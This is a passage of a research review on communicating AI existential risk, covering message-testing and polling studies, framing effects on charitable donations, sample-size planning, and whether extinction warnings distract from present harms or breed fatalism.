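The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% in the control group to roughly 70%. But it didn't make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two statements made them slightly less willing. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% signed when the survey gave them a link at the end. Estimates based on what people say they would do should allow for a gap of that size.

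*From Catastrophic to Concrete* mentions a possible reason. People in focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A fictional politician's speech also differs from a trade union campaign, and people may have become more worried about AI and jobs since 2024.

### An incident instead of an expert's warning

In July and August 2026, Engagious ran dial tests of messages about AI risk with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how much they liked what they heard. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

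By August, more was known about the Hugging Face incident, and the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people stopped dismissing the danger as scaremongering and describes the effect as "sizable".

The memo gives no scores or numbers of participants, and the two scripts differed in other ways. The July script claimed that AI is making people dumber, which didn't persuade users because they didn't think it was happening to them. The August script instead claimed that AI is dehumanising, which users received better, and admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes might have made the script more persuasive, though it is quite plausible that the incident mattered most, because listeners can judge a break-in for themselves but have to trust Altman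 to be persuaded by his warning.

The August script also prompted participants to talk about *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, possibly because it mentioned Hollywood. A speaker who makes the same admission may need to explain how the real danger differs from the films.

### Support for regulation without fear of extinction

In the July groups, participants supported all six AI policies that Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies in its recommended script include government testing for risks, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

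Support for oversight also seems to persist when pollsters ask about it differently. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, draws on a June 2026 poll that mostly made people choose between policies and presented each option with the strongest objection to it. The institute asked some questions in several ways and reports that support for oversight held up each time.

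If most people already support regulation, even a very good message may raise support only slightly, because there are few opponents left to persuade. A researcher might then conclude that the message failed, when the problem was the choice of question. Opinion would have more room to change on a harder question, such as whether people would accept higher prices or slower medical research in return for tighter rules.

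The way campaigners describe a policy may matter more than how much they frighten people. Conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted bureaucracy and were warier of "more regulation" as an idea than of particular measures. Some liberals accepted the measures but feared that companies would flout them or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" She might be reassured to hear who would run the tests and what would happen to a company that failed one, but a more alarming description of AI wouldn't answer her question.

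### Do the words matter?

Campaigners argue about whether to say "superintelligence", "loss of control" or something less technical. The study by Hou and colleagues comes closest to testing such choices, though it focused on words that make AI sound human. Besides the 97 people who read the warnings, 718 people read neutral articles about either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of the articles described AI in human terms, and the other half gave the same information without them. For example, some people read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

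Which version people read made little or no difference. The researchers compared 13 outcomes, including whom people blamed when AI caused harm and whether they feared losing control of it. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 and was inconclusive on the other. The researchers note that human-sounding language might still have an effect if people come across it every day for years.

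The experiment doesn't settle the argument about "superintelligence". A study that could settle it would need to compare two versions of a warning that differ only in the term used, and ask readers what they think the term means as well as how worried they are.

Definitions of AI seem to have some effect on understanding. In tests by the FrameWorks Institute, people first explained in their own words what AI is, and some described it as a conscious being that acts by itself. With the two most effective definitions, more people understood that AI detects patterns in data, and they were less likely to focus on consciousness. Only 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed, but people may not notice when they start describing something differently.

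### How long the effects last

The studies of extinction warnings measured effects right after the message, so they don't show whether anyone still held the new view a week later. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but didn't check whether the effects in its own research did.

About two months after their experiment on jobs, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. The statement people had read no longer had any detectable effect on whether they wanted politicians to intervene or on which policies they preferred.

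The effect may not have vanished completely. With around 750 people for each statement, the second survey would probably have detected a difference as large as the original 6.7 points, but could easily have missed one half that size. Between the surveys, Donald Trump had won the American election, the German government had collapsed, and about 40% of the participants had read at least one article or blog post about AI or automation. These may have weakened the effect of a politician's three-paragraph statement.

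The researchers suggest another reason, based on earlier work by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva. A message that only brings a subject to mind tends to wear off sooner than one that teaches people something. Most people already suspected that AI would destroy jobs, so the pessimistic statement may have told them little new. An explanation of why it might be hard to switch off a superintelligence could last longer, because fewer people have heard it. Testing this would require asking the same people again later, and a careful test would also ask whether they can still explain the reason.

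It also matters that people read the statement only once. Advertisers and political parties repeat their messages because they expect the effect of a single exposure to fade.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Depending on which of these studies a campaigner reads, they could decide to frighten people, give them hope, or avoid mentioning extinction. The results are easier to reconcile when we look at what each study compared.

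| Study | Compared with | What people judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | The same people beforehand | The chance that AI will cause extinction | Rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Johanna | A control group | Existential risk from AI, from 1 to 7 | Fearful article raised it most |
| Johanna | A control group | Support for a federal agency | All three articles raised it |
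| Battiston and colleagues | A control group | Whether politicians should intervene | Up 6.7 points after a pessimistic statement on jobs |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Other messages | Which message is most compelling | Existential risk came last |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The same people beforehand | The chance of extinction or a similar loss of power | Average rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
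| Engagious | Other groups who heard a different script | How convincing the script was | Incident did better than warnings from company heads |

Someone can find a message about extinction the least compelling of four and still think extinction is more likely after reading it. That person would correctly count as a success for the Observatory, which measured changes in belief, and as a failure for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which measured how compelling people found each message.

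A message can also affect beliefs and policy support differently within a single experiment. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two experiments to test a system that helps people write a story about living through a disaster. Participants describe their job, family and daily routine, and the system sets the scene and suggests how each sentence might continue. In one experiment, people wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical appointment because the government had cut funding for training specialists. In the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Neither experiment concerned AI risk. The researchers compared the writers with people who read a ready-made story on the same subject.

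Writing the story made both problems feel closer to people's own lives. In each experiment, the average writer felt closer to the problem than about 64% of the readers did, where 50% would mean no effect. Writing had a much larger effect on policy attitudes for satellite security, where the average writer was more supportive than about 70% of the readers, than for science funding, where the figure was about 56%. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also used a longer set of questions in the satellite experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

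*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends everyday harms partly because people can relate them to their own lives. The satellite result suggests this can work well, but the science funding result suggests it may not be enough when people already have firm opinions.

A message's effect also depends on when people see it. When the Observatory ran its study in 2023, few people named AI when asked what might cause extinction, so almost any news item on the subject would have told them something new. By September 2026, most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll were already concerned about the danger. Many readers of a similar article today would already have accepted or rejected its argument. The account of the Hugging Face incident may also become somewhat less persuasive as more people learn about it.

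Prior knowledge seems to matter for individuals as well. At the Harvard talk, the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, while the 32 who had heard a great deal about it raised theirs by an average of 3. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the newcomers' larger increase. In the experiment on science funding, the writing system made people who knew little about the subject more supportive, but barely changed the attitudes of those who knew more. For satellites, it changed both groups' attitudes.

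Balanced information drove people further apart in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, but the statements in the study by Battiston and colleagues mostly brought people closer together. The pessimistic statement made optimists more worried about jobs, and the optimistic statement reduced pessimists' demand for intervention. Perhaps AI was not yet a partisan issue in 2024, so people felt free to change their minds. Since then, American liberals and conservatives have moved apart on whether AI could end humanity, so repeating the experiment now might show that each side believes only the politician it already agrees with.

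## Does the way a risk is framed change whether people give money?

Nobody seems to have properly tested whether the framing of an existential risk affects donations. A search found only a handful of experiments in which people could give real money to groups working on AI safety, nuclear weapons, pandemics or future generations, and none compared donations between two descriptions of the same existential risk. Charities that work on these risks may have learned more from their own appeals, but the search covered only published research. The 2011 guess that a short introduction wouldn't change what people gave is therefore still mostly untested.

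The few experiments on this question suggest that people give less to prevent a future catastrophe than to help poor people now, and that a good argument might increase donations slightly. Researchers have studied giving to other causes much more, but most of that work concerns victims who already exist.

### Pennies for AI, nuclear and pandemic charities

In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) recruited 1,506 people who roughly matched the UK population and kept the 1,245 who understood the instructions. Participants earned 75 pence by filling in three questionnaires and could donate some of it. Three of the six charities offered fairly certain results for poor people (deworming drugs, cash and mosquito nets). The other three were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Center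 for Health Security, which works on epidemics.

Each participant first saw one charity of each kind and could give to either or neither. About 36% gave something, and 85% of those donors chose the charity with more certain results. Later, participants earned up to 98 pence more in two games and saw a single charity picked at random. If it helped poor people, 36.3% gave, and the average donor gave 27 pence. If it worked on a future catastrophe, 22.8% gave, and the average donor gave 21 pence. That comes to about 9.6 pence per person asked for the poverty charities and 4.7 pence, roughly half as much, for the catastrophe charities.

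The two kinds of charity differ in their victims, their timing and how certain their results are, so the gap could have several causes. Dislike of risk doesn't seem to be one of them, because people who avoided gambles with their own money were no more likely than others to pick the charity with certain results.

The researchers also had some participants read a short text on **expected value** before choosing. This is the idea that a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth more than a small but certain one. Others read about a made-up, nonsensical "midontic decision-theory" that gave the same advice. If both texts had raised gifts to the catastrophe charities equally, participants would probably have been following the advice rather than the reasoning. But only about 45 participants in each group gave anything, so the researchers call the result inconclusive.

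Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, tested a longer argument. They randomly assigned 969 Americans to three groups. One read four pages by the philosopher William MacAskill on why future people matter and wrote a short reflection. Another watched ten minutes of a lecture by him, and the control group filled in a personality questionnaire. All participants then learned that one of them would receive $10, and said how much of it they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work to protect humanity's future. Readers and viewers both offered more than the control group, but the effect was small. The average person in either group offered more than about 58% of the people in the control group did.

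Participants in this experiment had only a 1 in 969 chance of receiving $10, so promising to give it all away cost them about a cent on average. Those who had just read a case for helping future people could also guess the purpose of the next question, which may have influenced their answers. Consistent with this, they offered more than the control group even though their own beliefs hardly differed.

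In a further experiment, the researchers dealt with part of this problem by showing the control group a philosophy lecture on another subject. The 844 participants could earn money for the same fund, but not for themselves, by doing the dull work of picking out numbers on a page. MacAskill's lecture strengthened people's belief that the far future matters, but those who watched it did no more work than the control group. Both groups agreed to about 3.4 of 15 pages. Syropoulos and colleagues stress that people with stronger beliefs did more work, and infer that the lecture had an indirect effect, but showing it raised no extra money overall.

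In *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) gave 1,264 Americans points worth $5, $10 or $20 to keep or donate to charities that protect future generations, and paid out for ten of the participants. People given more money donated more dollars but the same share. Telling them that others had received more or less made no clear difference. People donated about two percentage points more of their money for each step higher they placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing. Those who felt a stronger duty to future generations also gave more. These last two findings are correlations and don't prove a cause. Everyone read the same description of the charities, so the study didn't test whether framing a risk differently changes giving.

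### Saying, giving away a bonus, and paying

Asking people whether they would donate measures stated intention, and people can say yes without giving anything. In the experiment on AI and jobs by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one. Asking people how much they like a cause is even less direct as a measure of giving. For *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,400 Americans how much they liked movements that direct resources to various causes. People liked work on pandemics about equally whether the description mentioned strengthening health systems or the possible "destruction of humanity". That should reassure a charity that worries about mentioning extinction, but it can't be used to predict donations.

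Most experiments in this field measure **gifts from money the researchers supplied**. Participants give up real money, but they may treat it differently from their wages. *Earmarking donations to boost study participation?* suggests that people feel less ownership of a donation when a researcher funds it. People may also treat money they earn during an experiment differently from a windfall. *The impact of timing and type of donation decision on charitable giving* offers only suggestive evidence that people who decide after working for the money feel entitled to it and give less.

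The amount of money involved also affects giving. *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* reports that when the sum was raised to as much as a young person's monthly salary, people gave more money but a much smaller share of it. Hardly anyone still gave more than half, though the average share stayed above 20%. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* describes a study of 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 from two wealthy donors. On average, they gave nearly $1,700 of it to charity. So people can be generous with large sums, at least when the money is a gift.

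**Gifts from people's own income** are what charities need, but they are much harder to study. *Framing and Social Information Nudges at Wikipedia* (2021) analyzes six trials of fundraising banners in Germany, which brought in nearly 23,000 donations worth €442,167. Two of the trials described the same number of donors as either "already" so many people or "but only" so many, and the "but only" wording brought in more donations. Framing can therefore change what people do with their own money. But Wikipedia was asking these readers to fund something they already used, and almost nobody thinks of pandemic prevention that way.

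People who understand existential risk and take it seriously may still give their money to other causes. *Where I am donating in 2024* is a first-person account by a donor who had worried about existential risk for more than a decade without ever donating directly to reduce it, partly from an emotional dislike of the cause. One person's account doesn't show how common this is.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

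A speaker might expect people to give more when more lives are at stake. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

| Birds saved each year | Average amount people said they would pay |
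|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

This is **scope insensitivity**, the tendency for concern or giving to rise little or not at all as the number of victims rises. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and decide how much to pay based on that image, which is the same however many birds there are.

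Economists who defended such surveys criticised the experiment. Michael Hanemann pointed out that it questioned people in shopping malls and also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who paid attention to the percentages might reasonably have seen three small losses. Exxon, which was facing claims over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for the research and stood to gain if surveys of this kind looked unreliable. Richard Carson later reviewed about 30 other tests and reported that in most of them people offered more money when more would be protected.

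However, people seem to notice large differences in scale but respond to them weakly. Yudkowsky's review describes a survey on contaminated drinking water by Carson and Robert Mitchell. When the stated risk of death rose about 600-fold, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

If giving works the same way, replacing "millions could die" with "billions could die" won't raise a charity's income much. We can't be sure it does, because these people only said in surveys what they would pay. Schubert and colleagues used a reminder about the long term that led more people to find extinction uniquely bad, but nobody seems to have tested whether it also increases donations.

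In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno (2024) asked 672 Americans whether they would rather treat three people for a lung disease now or 300 people in 50 years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average answer was 3.2. Some people may have ignored the numbers, and others may have reasoned that doctors would have a cure by then anyway.

### One child with a name

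Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people five one-dollar bills for filling in a survey, then handed them a donation request from the charity Save the Children. One version described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. Another gave statistics about millions of people short of food in Africa. In one of their experiments, people who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, those who read the statistics gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

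The **identifiable victim effect** is the tendency to give more to help one particular person than to help people described only by numbers. It led many fundraisers to conclude that they should tell one person's story and leave out the figures.

Later research has weakened the case for that advice. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 tests of the effect and found an average correlation of 0.05, so having an identified victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was larger when people saw a photograph of a single poor child who wasn't to blame for the situation. In a re-analysis of the same tests, Maximilian Maier and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that journals had probably published successful tests more readily than failures. They then repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

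The failed replication doesn't settle the question, because Maier's participants said what they would give in an imaginary situation, while Small's had the money in their hands. A story may move people more when they can act on it straight away. Still, the original experiments were small, and a large average effect looks unlikely.

The technique has a further problem for existential risks, since nobody can photograph a victim of a pandemic that hasn't happened, though a charity could invent one. Coleman and DeSteno asked people to imagine a woman called Mary falling ill 200 years from now. People felt less for her than for a Mary who was ill today, even though people in earlier experiments had expected present and future sufferers to be in about equal pain. The gap disappeared when participants spent 30 seconds imagining her face and the sounds she made. The researchers measured only feelings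 in that experiment, so it doesn't show that the exercise would raise money.

Imagining Mary also works only for people who will live and suffer. It might help a charity describe the survivors of a nuclear winter. But if humanity dies out, the Mary of 200 years from now is never born, so there is no one to picture. A story about extinction would have to be about someone alive when it happens, who could be the reader.

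### Giving to people who aren't born yet

The cleanest test of how time affects giving is another experiment by Coleman and DeSteno. They offered 2,448 Americans the chance to donate part of $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, and paid out for five of them. Half read that the charity helps people with lung disease today, and the rest read that it helps people 200 years from now. The average gift was $10.50 in the first group and $9.89 in the second, about 6% less.

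That is a surprisingly small drop for a delay of two centuries. It may mean that people care about future generations almost as much as about the living, or that they didn't take the date seriously. A charity that cuts air pollution obviously helps people now too, even if the description doesn't say so. Both groups also read that the charity was "highly effective" and that even small donations made a big difference. An AI safety organization could make the same claims, but readers might find them harder to believe.

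Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) report, in separate studies on climate change, that strengthening people's sense of responsibility for the future raised donations to an environmental charity. Lisa Zaval and colleagues (2015) appealed to the **legacy motive**, the wish to leave something good behind, by asking some people to write about how they wanted future generations to remember them. These people gave more of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity. Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2012) found that reminding people of death could also make them more generous towards future people, which is some evidence against the view that thoughts of death only make people defensive.

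Fiction may also increase donations. In *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, researchers in the UK showed people a five-and-a-half-minute animated story about climate change and let them give part of their earnings from the experiment to an environmental charity of their choice.

Most of these charities protect the environment, which people can see and already know how to protect. A donor who pays for a wood can imagine her grandchildren walking in it. If she helps prevent a pandemic instead, her grandchildren won't see the result or know to thank her. But extinction would wipe out every legacy, so a charity could present its work as protecting whatever else the donor hopes to leave behind. That framing seems worth testing.

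### Which fundraising advice carries over

Alexander Saeri and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier reviews of research on charitable giving and recommended four practices as the best supported. The last column of the table is a judgement about how well each would work for an existential risk.

| Practice | Would it work for an existential risk? |
|---|---|
| Emphasise individual beneficiaries | Poorly, since nobody can point to the people saved |
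| Make donations visible to others | Probably, since a donor's name can appear on any list |
| Describe what the donation achieves | Only partly, since the main result is a disaster that doesn't happen |
| Offer or mention tax relief | Yes, if the organisation qualifies for it |

Wording may matter less than campaigners hope. The two practices that carry over best don't depend on how the risk is described. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), people divided a bonus among appeals written by humans and by AI. The AI's appeals raised more, but whether a human or an AI wrote the appeal explained only about 0.2% of the variation in gifts.

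Short prompts can sometimes do better. In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges* (2017), researchers asked 1,800 Americans to donate part of a 50-cent fee. Prompting them to think about what was morally right raised donations. One of the two charities supported victims of the attack in Nice on 14 July 2016, and the researchers collected donations over the following three days, when few people needed an explanation of why those victims mattered. The prompt may have less effect on people who don't yet understand what the money is for.

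### Reasons for keeping the money

Many people may **doubt that a donation would help**. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes asked a separate group of 101 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each charity's work was to succeed. The mosquito net charity scored 7.4, while the AI, nuclear and epidemic charities scored between 4.1 and 4.3. Taken literally, a score of about 4 would mean a 40% chance of preventing nuclear war, which would be worth a very large amount of money, so these people probably meant something vaguer, such as "I'm not convinced". In the main experiment, participants who gave to a catastrophe charity rated its impact higher than other participants did. But they rated the charities after choosing one, so some may have been justifying their choice.

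Large funders add to the doubt that a small gift matters, because $20 looks pointless beside a foundation's millions. Townsend (2022), in *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective*, argues that small donors can still make a significant difference. He was a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, so readers may also want an independent source. His argument is also only for people who already want to protect the long-term future.

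The lack of a visible result is harder to overcome. A malaria charity can send a photograph of a village with its new nets. If a nuclear war doesn't happen this year, no charity can show that it would have happened otherwise. A charity can instead report a smaller step that somebody could check, such as "Our engineers found a fault in a hospital's disease-warning system, and the hospital has fixed it." It would have to admit that the repair may never prevent a pandemic.

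Donors are also wary of **unfamiliar organisations**, though this is unlikely to explain the whole gap in the experiment. Few people have heard of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but most probably hadn't heard of the deworming charity either, and the researchers told participants that Giving What We Can recommended all six charities. Unfamiliarity may matter more when a letter comes from a charity without any recommendation.

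A different frame could address some of these doubts. By beginning an appeal with the remedy rather than the number of deaths, fundraisers can explain what the money buys instead of leaving readers to work it out.

### A test that could give an answer

Researchers have wanted better evidence for some time. The forum user So Low Growth, in *So Low Growth's Shortform*, proposed a competition to find the argument that most increases donations to protect the long-term future, and knew of no earlier test. A commenter replied that the harder problem was persuading people to choose these causes over other charities. More recently, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025) sought at least $25,000 to test which messages about AI lead people to act. It had raised nothing two weeks before its December 2025 deadline.

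A simple experiment can test whether framing affects donations. Suppose a charity that works on engineered pandemics wants to know whether to begin its appeal with the victims or the remedy. Researchers write two appeals of the same length with the same facts, one opening with what the disease would do and the other with a system that would detect it early. They randomly assign each participant to read one. Everyone receives a $2 bonus and can keep it, give some to this charity or give some to a well-known medical charity. By including the medical charity, researchers can see whether a frame increases total giving or only shifts money between charities.

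Before starting, the researchers have to decide how many people they need. Suppose 40% of those who read about the victims give to the pandemic charity, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 45% among those who read about the remedy. They use the usual 5% level, which means that if the frames worked equally well, they would wrongly announce a difference only 5% of the time. They also want 80% **power**, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people in each group is then about

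(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the share of givers varies by chance from one sample to another. The last number is the square of the rise in that share, so halving the rise researchers want to detect roughly quadruples the number of people they need.

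| Rise from 40% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 9,500 |
| 5 points | About 1,530 |
| 10 points | About 385 |
| 11 points | About 300 |

With 300 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a rise of about 11 points or more. If the true rise were 5 points, they would have about a 24% chance of finding it, so they would probably conclude that framing makes no difference. Any statistically significant rise they did measure would be at least 8 points, which would overstate the true 5-point rise by more than half.

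Bonuses for two groups of 1,530 people would total $6,120 before recruitment costs, which a university or large charity could afford. The researchers should preregister the share of people who give as their main result, so they aren't tempted to pick out a subgroup that shows an effect by chance. They should also ask participants a few questions about how the detection system works, in case one appeal raises more money but leaves readers understanding less.

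The experiment would still be about a $2 bonus, not people's own income. The charity could instead send the two appeals to real potential donors, but far fewer of them would give. If one person in 1,000 donates, detecting a 10% increase in that rate takes about 1.6 million people for each appeal. In its trials, Wikipedia showed each banner between 1.2 million and 6.6 million times, and the smallest change in the donation rate it could reliably detect was still 7% to 13%. A charity with 20,000 names on its mailing list is too small to choose between two similar letters this way. It would do better to use the results of a larger experiment, or to join with other charities to test the same two frames.

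## Can warning the public do harm?

Critics think some warnings about extinction do harm. Such warnings might draw attention away from people AI is already harming, convince listeners that nothing can help, use up trust that scientists will need later, or advertise the technology they warn about.

### Attention to present harms

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss unlikely disasters, but discussing them could still do harm.

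In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the sets would differ only in subject. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely and serious those outcomes were.

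The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, they also slightly raised ratings of its ability to cause present harms. One result, from the second study, favours the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for running many tests. In the larger third study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. A simple average of the two results is about 0.15 points lower, which is small and could also be due to chance.

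But people in these experiments could give every problem a high rating, so they didn't have to care less about biased software in order to care more about extinction. The critics, however, are mostly worried about competition for grants and new laws. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention.

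The idea behind the charge predates the argument about AI. According to the **finite pool of worry** hypothesis, also called the worry budget, people can only worry so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one. Concern about climate change did fall after the 2008 recession, and COVID-19 later gave people a much bigger reason to worry about something else.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021). On three of four measures, people thought climate change was about as serious during the pandemic as before it. On the fourth, the threat to themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

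Support for policies may shift more easily. In April 2020, Ann Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to a short survey about either the coronavirus or climate change (*Credible Threat*, 2020). At the end, 800 of them could tick any of six kinds of research they wanted the government to fund, three for each threat.

| Average number ticked, out of three | After questions on the coronavirus | After questions on climate change |
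|---|---|---|
| Pandemic research | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Climate research | 0.61 | 1.00 |

People supported more research on whichever threat they had just been thinking about, which the researchers regard as partial support for a worry budget. However, every participant answered questions about one threat or the other, so the result doesn't show whether the coronavirus questions lowered support for climate research or the climate questions raised it. People who supported more research on one threat also tended to support more on the other (a correlation of 0.41), so the two causes share many supporters.

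*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a later review, calls the evidence for the finite pool of worry mixed. On balance, someone who hears about extinction by AI probably won't care less about present harms. The claim that such warnings distract from present harms is more plausible for limited resources, such as front pages and parliamentary time. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* reports that a House of Lords committee said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The committee seems to have had these limited resources in mind. None of these studies measured what legislators or editors did.

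### Expecting the end and giving up

In March 2026, news sites reported that nearly a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime. If those people had given up on the future, warnings that convinced more people to expect the same might do more harm than good.

The figure comes from Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive and respond*. It describes only the 1,409 Americans in the main study, 28.9% of whom agreed. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime*, applied it to people in both the US and Canada and mentioned a survey of 3,400 people, but the rest of those people took part in six pilot studies. The main sample also doesn't mirror the country, because the researchers recruited Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Jews, Muslims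 and nonreligious people in order to compare them.

Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia. The 28.9% figure is therefore not the share who expect extinction.

The researchers measured five beliefs about the end of the world. Each participant then read about one kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and said how serious it was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it.

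| Belief | Question behind it | How people who scored high tended to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the end come? | Saw greater risk and were more willing to support extreme action |
| Human cause | Will people bring it about? | Saw greater risk and were more willing to support extreme action |
| Divine cause | Will a god or other supernatural force bring it about? | Were less willing to support extreme action |
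| Personal control | Can I influence what happens? | Tolerated more risk and were more willing to support extreme action |
| Emotional value | Will the end turn out to be good? | Tolerated more risk and were more willing to support extreme action |

The table combines UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* and Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026). The row on personal control comes from StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). The researchers had no explanation for the finding in the last row, that people who welcome the end want drastic measures to prevent it.

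People who expect the end soon don't seem to have given up. They want more done about global risks than other people do, unless they think the matter is in God's hands. But the researchers asked about an odd set of actions, namely spending 10% of national income on the risk, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. Someone who wants safety tests for AI might well reject all three, and some people might want to overthrow the government for reasons unrelated to global risks. The survey also can't show that expecting the end makes people see greater risks, because worry about AI or war could lead people to expect the end.

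Some people may not mean what they tell pollsters. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near, and 8% said it would come that December, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans, as they might have if they had expected never to repay them.

Fatalism is probably a bigger danger when a warning offers no remedy, as research on fear appeals suggests, or when listeners think people can't affect the outcome. A speaker is unlikely to talk anyone out of a prophecy in ten minutes but doesn't need to, because most participants in every religious group agreed that humans play a part in the fate of the species. The speaker could ask believers to help prevent a war or pandemic that would kill millions, whatever they expect at the end of time.

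### False alarms

Many listeners will point out that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. But whether the warnings were foolish or sensible, nobody would survive to see a warning of extinction come true. Scientists who give such warnings therefore can't build up a record of correct predictions the way weather forecasters can.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has avoided the problem since 1947 with its Doomsday Clock, which represents the danger to humanity as a time just before midnight. It now stands at 85 seconds to midnight, according to Nautilus' *What doomsday prophecies say about us*. No event can prove the clock wrong, because midnight has no date and a second doesn't represent any particular amount of risk. This also means people can't tell how much worse 85 seconds is than the 17 minutes of 1991. Some people may have stopped listening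 after nearly 80 years, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of the clock's effect on trust.

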